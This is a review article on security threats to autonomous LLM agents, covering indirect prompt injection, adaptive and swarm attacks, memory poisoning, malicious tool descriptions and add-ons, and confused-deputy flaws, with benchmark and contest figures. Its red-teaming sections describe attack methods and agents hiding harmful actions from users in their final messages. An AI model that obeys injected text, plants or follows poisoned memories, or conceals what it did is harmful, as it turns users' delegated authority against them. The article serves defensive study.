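# Security and Misuse Risks of Autonomous LLM Agents: Attacks, Misinformation and Dual Use

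## What an autonomous agent is and why autonomy adds risk

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is an LLM that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through other software and reads the result, with little supervision between steps. Programmers were the first to use agents at scale, and other people now use them to draft documents, analyse data and handle correspondence. Agents need access to files, accounts and credentials to do this work, and most of the security problems begin with that access.

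The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires the system to keep state from one turn to the next and form plans toward a goal. The broader definition is easier to apply to usage records, while the narrower one specifies the features that worry security researchers.

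### The agent loop

A small-business owner might use an assistant that can read their email, search the web, and send messages and payments. The owner asks it to pay the invoices due this week and report which payments it made.

The software around the model first assembles a single text containing standing instructions from the company that built the assistant, a description of each available tool, and the user's request, which sets the goal. The model reads this text and writes a plan to find the invoices, check the amounts and account numbers, pay them, and report back. It then produces a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something, in this case search the inbox. The surrounding software, rather than the model, recognises the request, runs the search with the user's login, and adds the result, say four emails, to the end of the text.

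The loop then repeats. The model rereads the whole text, which now includes the four emails, and chooses the next step. Three invoices look routine. The fourth gives a new account number, so the model calls the search tool and reads the supplier's web page before requesting the payment. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) describes the same cycle, in which the agent takes in each tool's output as new information and refines its plan accordingly. The loop ends when the model writes a final message instead of a tool call, or when the program or the user stops it. By then, the user has written one sentence of the text, while suppliers and a website owner have written much of the rest.

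### What tools, memory, permissions and other agents add

Without tools, the worst an assistant can do is write something false or harmful, which a person may or may not act on. With a payment tool, it can send money before anyone reviews its output. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a chatbot with no access to other systems and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

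Memory can carry an agent's error into later sessions. Suppose the assistant saves a note that the fourth supplier has changed banks. If the note is wrong, next month's payment will also go to the wrong account, in a session where nobody mentions the change and nothing looks odd. Chu describes an attack in which a document that the agent retrieves during a routine web search corrupts its long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. Su and colleagues also include the case in which a model, without any attacker, invents a fact, stores it and later reasons from it.

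An agent's permissions add to the risk. The mail server and the bank treat the assistant as the user because it presents the user's credentials. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do with the permissions a user grants, observes that delegation hands over authority as well as data, and that the authority is less visible. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds that broad or long-lived permissions increase the risk because they violate least privilege, the old design rule that a program should have only the permissions its present task needs. For example, an assistant with standing permission to make any payment has more authority than it needs when no invoice is due.

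Agents can also receive input from other agents. The supplier's billing agent may answer the assistant's question about the new account, and the assistant may hand the payment to a finance agent. The user may never see the messages between these agents.

In *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) review 247 papers and model agent security as an interaction of information flow, delegated authority and persistent state. They find that most research so far concerns injected instructions and tool hijacking, and that corrupted memory and attacks that spread between agents are only now becoming central concerns.

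These risks grow the longer an agent runs unattended. Suppose, for illustration, that each item an agent reads has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leading it into a damaging action. The chance of at least one damaging action over *n* items is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for ten items and 39% for five hundred. A person who approves each step can stop the agent at any point, while someone who reads only the final message finds out about the damage afterwards, if at all.

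### The confused deputy

Conventional programs can keep instructions separate from data. When a web shop looks up a customer in its database, a careful programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a slot for the name, so the database treats whatever the customer types as a name. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, emails and web pages as one stream of text. Developers mark the source of each part and train models to take these marks into account, but the marks are also text, and the model's learned tendency to rely on them can fail. The model may therefore follow an order contained in an email.

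A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it holds legitimately. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a directory where the system also kept its billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Agents can be misused in the same way, which *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

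*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case much like the email assistant. A user authorises an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox, but one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction. The sub-agent then calls the payment service with a valid credential, and the service makes the payment. No password has been stolen, and the service has no way to detect that a stranger's email led to the payment.

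The paper also explains how agents differ from the operating systems of Hardy's day. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the wording of the prompt. Its authority passes through a chain of people, companies and programs, and hostile requests are embedded in ordinary content instead of arriving as explicit commands. Probabilistic decisions are probably the most awkward difference for a defender, since an agent that ignores a hostile email in one trial may obey it in the next.

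Some writers use the term more narrowly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the deputy as an agent with a permission that its user lacks. For example, an employee asks the company assistant for everyone's salaries, and the assistant, which can open the personnel database, complies. This definition excludes the case of the business owner with the poisoned inbox, who has every right to make payments, though the wider sense covers both.

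*DelegateGuard* puts the permission check outside the model because the confusion arises inside it. When the model proposes an upload, an email or a memory write, separate software decides whether the permissions the user granted cover it. Other defences try to make the model harder to confuse.

### Degrees of autonomy, and how far agents run unattended

An agent is more autonomous the more it does between one human decision and the next, and the more latitude it has in doing it. An assistant that prepares payments for approval has little autonomy. One that watches the inbox around the clock and pays whatever falls due has a lot. Adaptiveness varies separately: an agent is more adaptive the more its behaviour changes in response to what it encounters. Most agents revise a plan when a search comes back empty. An agent with memory carries the change over to later tasks, and Reflexion, a system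 that Su and colleagues cite, evaluates its own failures and writes itself new prompts. (An "adaptive attack" is something else, namely an attack that someone revises in response to how the defended system behaves.)

Su and colleagues sort agents into five levels, from scripted question-answering bots to a hypothetical fully autonomous agent. The lower levels are useful, but the top one is odd because it requires both full autonomy and alignment with human values, and an agent could easily have the first without the second. Usage data also suggest that chatbots and agents lie on a continuum. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's agent Codex with its chatbot ChatGPT over a week in June 2026 and found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool.

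Agents are now widely used. OpenAI said that Codex and its office counterpart, ChatGPT Work, had more than 35 million weekly users at the end of September, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (IT之家, 2026). The figure in July was 10 million, which The Next Web (2026) noted was a company estimate and counted users, not the agents they ran. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

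Most stretches of unattended work are short. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in the months before February 2026, though by January the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Heavy users also run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on a day in June. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, because it adds together the time of agents running in parallel. Both sets of figures predate "dots", which OpenAI launched in September. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, describes them as persistent agents that retain context and keep working over time.

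Anthropic's data also show that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That interpretation is reasonable for a programmer watching the screen, but less reassuring for an agent that works through an inbox overnight. Across Anthropic's wider customer traffic, humans were less involved in complex tasks, which are the hardest to oversee. They had some involvement in 67% of tool calls on those tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones.

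Irreversible actions made up 0.8% of calls in the same traffic, or about 8,000 in a sample of almost a million. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review the work later.

Some companies have become warier. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports a VentureBeat survey of firms that deploy autonomous agents. The share of respondents that let agents make some changes to live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a steep drop in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

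### Who is at fault

When an agent does damage, the remedy depends on who wanted the damage done.

In the first case, an outsider hijacks an honest user's agent through indirect prompt injection. The outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. For example, a stranger sends the business owner an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant pays the stranger. Vetting the user doesn't help because the user is honest, but the defender benefits from the fact that the user and the developer both want the agent restrained. Natanzi and Tang pair this attacker with four defenses: labels that record where content came from, lists of approved sources, isolation of untrusted text, and least privilege. Hardened models and a confirmation step before the agent sends money also help.

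A user may also direct an agent to do harm. The owner of the same assistant could have it write to thousands of strangers, posing as a supplier with a new bank account. The agent would be doing what its user asked, so this is not a confused deputy problem. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and in a jailbreak the user tries to make a model do what its safeguards forbid. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, which attacks the separation between instructions and data. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Natanzi and Tang note that the two can overlap, since injected text may also try to make a model break its safety rules.

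A malicious user often needs no jailbreak, because the request looks innocent. A capability is dual-use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, an impostor committing fraud can send the same polite notice of changed bank details as a real supplier. Requests to find flaws in software, or to run many accounts that argue for one opinion, can be just as hard to judge. Defences against this kind of misuse include refusal training, rate limits, monitoring for abuse, rules about who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities, and ways for outsiders to recognise an agent when they meet one. Least privilege does little, since the user owns the permissions and wants them used. Chu's survey of 116 papers on agent security excludes misuse by humans, which a separate literature covers.

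Finally, an agent can do harm that nobody intended. The assistant might mistake a reminder for a second invoice and pay twice, or trust an outdated web page and give a customer false information. Chu stresses that authorised actions that are harmless alone can cause harm in combination. For example, a user might allow the assistant to read and reply to emails, and it might then quote a confidential price from one email in a reply to a competitor. Su and colleagues include a more troubling possibility, a model that appears cooperative while it pursues some other goal.

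A filter for hostile text doesn't help in such cases, because they involve no hostile text. Tight permissions and spending caps still limit the loss. Checks on the agent's reasoning and proposed actions may catch the mistake before the payment is sent. The agent can also stop to ask a question. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

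A bank statement doesn't show who was at fault for a misdirected payment. To distinguish a hijacking from fraud or a mistake, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read, what instructions it had and what it did. For an assistant of this kind, that record contains much of the user's private correspondence.

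## Instructions hidden in the material an agent reads

Anyone who knows the business owner's email address can send text for the assistant to read, and an indirect prompt injection needs little more than that. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or find a flaw in the mail server.

### From a stranger's email to a tool call

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which the owner of an inbox asks an agent whether anything urgent has come in. The inbox holds a message about a contract deadline, which the attacker wants the owner to miss. The attacker controls only the body of a marketing email in the same inbox.

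When the assistant calls its mail tool, the surrounding software adds the contents of the inbox to the text that the model reads. This can include text that the owner would not see in a mail program, such as white letters on a white background, image descriptions and print too small to notice. Instructions can also reach the model without the owner opening anything. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report on tools that criminals advertise to each other, describes a calendar invitation with instructions in the agenda. The victim's calendar added the invitation automatically, so an agent that summarised the day's meetings would read it.

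The attacker's instructions sit in the same text as the user's request, and the model may fail to tell them apart. Ignoring every instruction in every email would be a poor fix because some are legitimate, such as a supplier's note that a payment needs a reference number. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that attackers commonly exploit this by presenting their task as a step that the user's own task requires. Other injections imitate a message from the developer or the model's own reasoning, so that the instructions seem to come from a source the model has learned to trust.

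If the model complies, it writes a tool call that marks the deadline email as read. The mail server carries it out, and the model then answers the owner's question with a summary that omits the deadline. The agent's log records the tool call, but few people read such long logs, and the model may invent an innocent reason for what it did. One of the invitations that Proofpoint examined even told the agent to delete the injected text afterwards. An injection can also add a note to the assistant's memory or spread to another agent, so that the damage continues after the session ends.

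### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of tries in which the attacker achieves their goal, or its complement, the resistance rate. Some count each attempt separately, while others count a whole scenario as a success for the attacker if any one of many attempts works. These two methods can produce very different rates for the same model.

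Early benchmarks such as AgentDojo, from 2024, placed a prewritten attack in a tool's output and checked whether the agent obeyed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 these fixed attacks no longer worked on the newest models. This was progress against known attacks, but it didn't show how the models would do against an attacker who read their responses and tried again.

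In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Each attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how the defended system responded to them, and revised the most promising ones. A language model did the revising in some experiments, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm or a gradient method did it in others. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the twelve defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

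Some of the twelve defences target jailbreaks. Those aimed at prompt injection failed in instructive ways:

- Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, adaptive ones more than 95%.
- Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% to 96% on the same benchmark.
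- Four detectors screen text for signs of an attack. Three of them let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and PIGuard, the best of them, let through 71%.
- MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from the injected text and not from the user. Attackers who knew nothing of this check succeeded 76% of the time. Attackers who knew the design wrote texts that behaved differently in the two runs, and reached 95%.

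Detection is especially hard because many of the texts that got past the detectors contain nothing openly hostile and read like dull notices about office procedure. A detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, against the detectors, let the attack program see the detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email normally can't. They defend these generous conditions as standard practice in security, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. They also warn against ranking the twelve defences by these figures, because the benchmarks differed. Detectors still stop careless attackers, and the paper recommends them as one component among several. The results mainly discredit the earlier near-zero figures, which measured how well a defence handled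 attacks its designers already had.

Human attackers still outperformed automated ones in 2025. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents. Dziemian and colleagues describe one it organised with several leading AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts.

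Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded in 4.8% of attempts. The developer's training methods seem to have mattered more than general ability. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 4.8% for agents that called tools to 3.1% for agents that operated a screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

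An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no hint of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the message. Earlier benchmarks had ignored concealment, a serious omission because a user who notices a strange payment can call the bank.

Because of this rule, the headline rates understate how often the agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the target action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message passed the check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% headline rate. Claude Opus 4.5 acted on the injection in roughly 2% of attempts. Its final message passed the check in about 24% of those cases and usually revealed what it had done.

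In other respects the contest favoured the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. A criminal writing to the business owner would have to guess what the owner will ask, which tools the assistant has and how it refers to individual emails. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to attack. In a later rerun of successful attacks, 30% worked against Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off.

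Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Even as a bound, the rates need care because each attack had only one turn, so the contest did not test attackers who build up a deception over several exchanges. The average also includes many clumsy attempts from a mixed crowd, and a small number of skilled participants contributed disproportionately to the results.

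Some successful attacks also worked in other scenarios and on other models, which is perhaps more worrying than the success rates. One template, in which the attacker tells the model that it is inside a simulation with special controls, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers also reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, and between 44% and 81% of them succeeded on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5.

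Developers have since made their models resistant to many of these attacks. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

### An attacking team of sixteen agents

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether such low figures meant that developers had solved the problem. In November 2026 they published a test with a stronger attacker. They generated 100 scenarios, each with a user's task and an unrelated tool call that the attacker tries to provoke. In one, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to enter blood pressure readings in a health tracker.

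The target actions are deliberately harmless. A model may refuse to send a password to a stranger because it recognises theft, even if it has mistaken the stranger's text for a legitimate instruction. Harmless targets give it no such reason to refuse, so the test shows whether it can tell whose instructions to follow. Kurakin and colleagues add that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but together they can form a ransomware attack. Still, harmless targets make the test harder for the defending model than obviously criminal ones would, so the success rates would not carry over directly to theft or fraud.

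The attacker was a team of 16 agents in eight pairs, all running on the same model. Each agent wrote a candidate text, tried it on the defending model, read the score and response, and revised. The agents also posted notes for one another and could look up the best candidates found so far. They started with a store of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Each agent had 20 tries per scenario, for a total of at most 320 queries, and a single success counted as a win for the attacker.

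The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt when Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, powered the team.

| Defending model | Resisted for 150 queries | Resisted for all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
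| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They score well on tests of general ability but had almost no resistance to this attacker.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers and other external protections that Google places around the Gemini models in its products, so the table shows how the models perform without them. In a smaller test with Google's standard protections on, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. But the attacker in that test used a weaker model and had only 25 queries per scenario, so the test doesn't show how much the protections helped. The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

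The attacker's strength made a large difference. When Gemini 3.8 Flash or any of the older Flash models powered the attacking team, Gemini 4 Argon resisted for 150 queries in every scenario. When a copy of itself powered the team, it did so in 87% of scenarios. The stronger attacker settled on promising ideas faster, was better at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task, and chose less suspicious wording. A defence that looks perfect against current attackers may therefore do much worse as attackers improve, unless the defending models improve as quickly.

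Keeping a model's reasoning secret helps it resist attacks a little. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 100% of scenarios when the Flash 3.8 team could read only its answers, and in 92% when the team could also read its reasoning.

### From one attempt to many

An attack that succeeds in only 0.5% of attempts is still a risk, because an attacker can send 200 emails at almost no cost. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability 0.005, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

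Real attempts are not independent, for several reasons. Some raise the chance of at least one success and others lower it. One reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. In the Gray Swan contest, nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the final results. If participants spread their attempts evenly, the success rate in the other 13 would be about 1.4% per attempt, and 200 attempts on one of those would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. In the 24 unbroken scenarios, all 200 would fail. For a scenario picked at random, the chance is therefore about 33%, roughly half of what the simple formula gives.

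Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who sees a near miss can improve on it. Kurakin's figures show signs of this. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries. If every query had the same independent chance of success, the model would have resisted in about 74% of scenarios at 320 queries, but it resisted in 66%. With only 100 scenarios, the gap could partly be luck. But differences in difficulty between scenarios should have pushed the figure above 74%, so learning is the more likely explanation.

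An attack text that succeeds can also be reused. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. An attacker can therefore make the 200 failed attempts in private, on a rented copy of the model, and send the business owner only the email that worked. Sending that email to 200 businesses with the same assistant could hijack many of the assistants or none, depending on how closely their set-ups match the attacker's test set-up. The half-percent success rate averages over both beginners' experiments and finished attacks, so it is not the owner's risk from each hostile email.

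For the same reason, similar models can have very different rates if one is measured per attempt and the other per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts in the contest, or about 320 per scenario, and attacks succeeded in 35% of scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 34% after 320 queries. The tests differ in many ways, so the match is partly coincidence, but comparing Opus's rate of 0.5% per attempt with Gemini's 34% per scenario would make Opus look vastly safer.

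### Injection by criminals and others

Hidden instructions to AI systems are already on the public web, but most are not attempts at theft. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an archive from October 2025 and confirmed about 12,000 injections on 9,676 pages, or eight pages per million. Site operators placed 81% of them on their own sites. Many were jokes or nuisances, such as an order to reply with random numbers. Others were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, expose automated visitors or improve the standing of a product or person. Only 2% were in visitors' comments, the obvious route for an outsider.

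Hidden instructions rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. The smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model distinguish a hidden comment from an article, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It judged most of them crude and saw little use of the advanced techniques that researchers had already published. Some would have deleted a user's files if an agent had obeyed them, but these looked like experiments or pranks.

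Both searches began with stock phrases typical of known injections, so they would miss an attack written as a plausible office notice, the kind that evaded the detectors in 2025. Neither covered email or private documents, which make up most of what an agent like the owner's reads. The surveys provide good evidence that amateur injection is common and growing, but little about skilled attackers.

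Security companies have found a few clear cases of criminal use. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, reported the first injection it had seen that was meant to get a scam advertisement past an AI reviewer. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists other injections on live websites, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal access keys.

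The best documented case is a payment scam described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. Criminals set up a website that posed as documentation for programming software and pushed it up the search rankings. They hid text on the page telling coding agents that buying a $3 licence key would fix an error, and explaining how to pay. They used the visible text to try the same trick on human programmers. Zscaler had an agent with a payment tool visit the site in a sealed test environment, running it on 26 models in turn. Four of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit, so the test shows the worst case.

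Zscaler found no agent outside its laboratory that had paid. The criminals' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, which suggests the money came from earlier frauds.

A market for such attacks is also forming. Proofpoint found sellers on closed criminal forums offering programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The quality varies. In one PDF, the sellers had put the instruction where an agent might never read it, though a service that checks files with many virus scanners found nothing wrong with the document. Proofpoint had not yet seen criminals use hidden-text attacks regularly or on a large scale. Its researchers suspect that criminals have had little reason to switch because deceiving people still works so well.

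The lack of confirmed victims is only mildly reassuring. The Gray Swan contest rewarded injections that leave the user with a normal-looking answer, and a business that loses money to such an injection may blame a mistake by the assistant or by its own staff.

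## Attacks that persist in memory, arrive through tools or pass between agents

Deleting a hostile email doesn't end an attack if the assistant has already saved a note from it, installed an add-on it recommended or passed its instructions to another agent.

### How a planted memory reaches a later session

Some agents keep notes and standing rules in a file. Others save each finished task with the steps that solved it, and retrieve the most similar ones as worked examples for new requests. Both kinds are vulnerable to memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or hostile content in what the agent stores and later retrieves.

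*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the business owner's situation. An imported note tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a rule. Someone then removes the note, but when the user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent still names the attacker's company in an otherwise normal document.

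*MemSecBench* (2026), another test of agent memory, counts an attack as successful only if the agent stores the hostile content, recalls it later, acts under its influence and causes the intended harm. Many published success rates cover only some of these steps.

Wang and colleagues tested two agents in 288 cases: Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Counting only cases in which the agent had stored a rule from outside material, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later sessions, depending on the agent and the model behind it. In about 56% of these later sessions, it followed the rule, finished the user's task and did nothing that looked odd. The first session also asked the agent to adopt a working convention, which probably made it more likely to store the rule.

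A smaller test by the same team counts every run, which avoids the first problem. Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 5.5, viewed a web page with an image containing a request to remember a preference for one seller. In a later session, it favoured that seller in 40% of runs, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

Planted rules lose their effect slowly. Claude Code, running GPT-5, followed 70% of the rules it had stored when the next session began immediately, and 60% after four unrelated sessions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) also found that after five harmless tasks, planted memories still worked well in several settings.

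How an agent loads its memory greatly affects how vulnerable it is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared OpenClaw with Hermes, another open-source agent, and found Hermes much more vulnerable. Hermes copies its saved memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the model searches for it.

### Planting records that look like experience

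If many people share an agent, an attacker may be able to poison its memory just by asking questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents one such attack, MINJA, whose targets include a hospital agent that looks up patients' records.

The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a false remark that A's data is now filed under patient B. The agent looks up B and saves the question with its reasoning. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the remark each time. The agent retrieves its earlier answers as examples and fills in the missing link from A to B itself. By the end, its memory holds innocent-looking questions about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor later asks for A's prescriptions, the agent retrieves these records because the questions are similar, and may return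 B's prescriptions.

Dong and colleagues tried this on three agents, usually mixing 15 attack questions with 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack questions planted a record, and 76.8% of the later test questions about the victim produced the false reasoning. The rate of false reasoning ranged from 57% on one hospital database to 99% for a shopping agent.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The main tests used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, and the planted records made up a large share of a small memory. When the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100, the success rate fell from 69% to 31% on one hospital database but stayed above 80% on the other and for the shopping agent. The attack also needs a shared memory, so an assistant that keeps a separate memory for the business owner is safe from it unless the attacker takes over the owner's account.

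Screening the questions didn't work well either. A filter written for the hospital attack caught 131 of 135 attack questions on one database but none of those aimed at the shopping agent. A more general filter flagged 34 of 50 harmless hospital questions.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) plant records that look like past successes in an agent's memory. They target a data-analysis agent that runs code it finds in documents. The attacker supplies a document that looks like project documentation, and the code in it builds a memory of 100 sound examples and 10 unsafe ones, such as an example of skipping a data check and marking it as passed.

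The agent then received 12 ordinary requests and retrieved 48 records in total. Unsafe records made up 9% of the memory but 48% of the records retrieved (23 of 48). The attacker had written the unsafe records to resemble common requests. The agent also ran two searches, one by wording and one by meaning, and a record needed to match only one of them.

This experiment measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have copied the unsafe steps. It also used a small sample of twelve handwritten requests. An attacker whose code the agent will run can already do a lot of damage without touching the agent's memory. The more useful finding is that a few well-placed bad records can crowd out many good ones in retrieval.

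### False descriptions and malicious add-ons

An agent learns what a tool does from a written description, which usually gives the tool's name, its purpose and the inputs it needs. The agent's developer may write these descriptions, but outside services also supply them, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software.

The model reads the tool descriptions before it chooses a tool, so a false description can affect the model even if it never uses that tool. Suppose the business owner connects a currency converter whose description claims that the converter must check every invoice before payment. The assistant may send all its invoices to the converter's operator. The payments would still go through correctly, so the owner would have little reason to investigate. The operator could also supply an honest description at first and change it later.

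Add-ons give attackers more opportunities to attack an agent. In OpenClaw, a skill is an add-on containing written instructions, and sometimes code, that teach the agent a new task. Anyone can publish one on the ClawHub marketplace, which scans for malware but doesn't require human review.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested a malicious skill against OpenClaw running on five different models. The skill's set-up steps included adding instructions to the agent's configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on to another agent. The skill succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 51% when the attack arrived through a web link and 55% when it arrived as a direct message. Against Kimi K2.5, the most resistant of the five models,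 the skill succeeded in 53% of trials. The models seem to have learned to follow set-up steps when installing something, as people do.

Hermes scans new skills with more than 65 rules. The scanner blocked the original attacks every time, but it flagged none of the reworded versions, which succeeded in 57% of trials. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model in their study, so other models might have resisted more of the reworded attacks.

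### The July 2026 demonstrations

Four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the attacks share an underlying flaw, although one of them, involving Claude for Chrome, shows that the flaw need not be in the model. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's Claude read and act in a user's web accounts.

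Manifold Security found that another extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome start any of nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it starts a task, but it didn't check whether a person had clicked. According to The Hacker News (2026), the other extension must be able to run code on Claude's website, and by default the user still has to approve the task. If the user has turned on the mode that lets Claude act without asking, the task runs silently.

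Anthropic had already restricted outside extensions to a fixed set of tasks in May, after an earlier flaw. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that this fix limited the possible requests but didn't check who made them. Manifold found the same code in place eight releases later. It also reported a second flaw, which Anthropic classed as informational, arguing that only its own systems set the parameter involved.

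Manifold reproduced the flaws with the Opus, Sonnet and Fable models, which, as TechRadar points out, suggests the problem lay in the extension's design. In this confused deputy attack, the model receives what looks like a genuine request from its user, with no hidden text, so training it to resist injection would not have helped.

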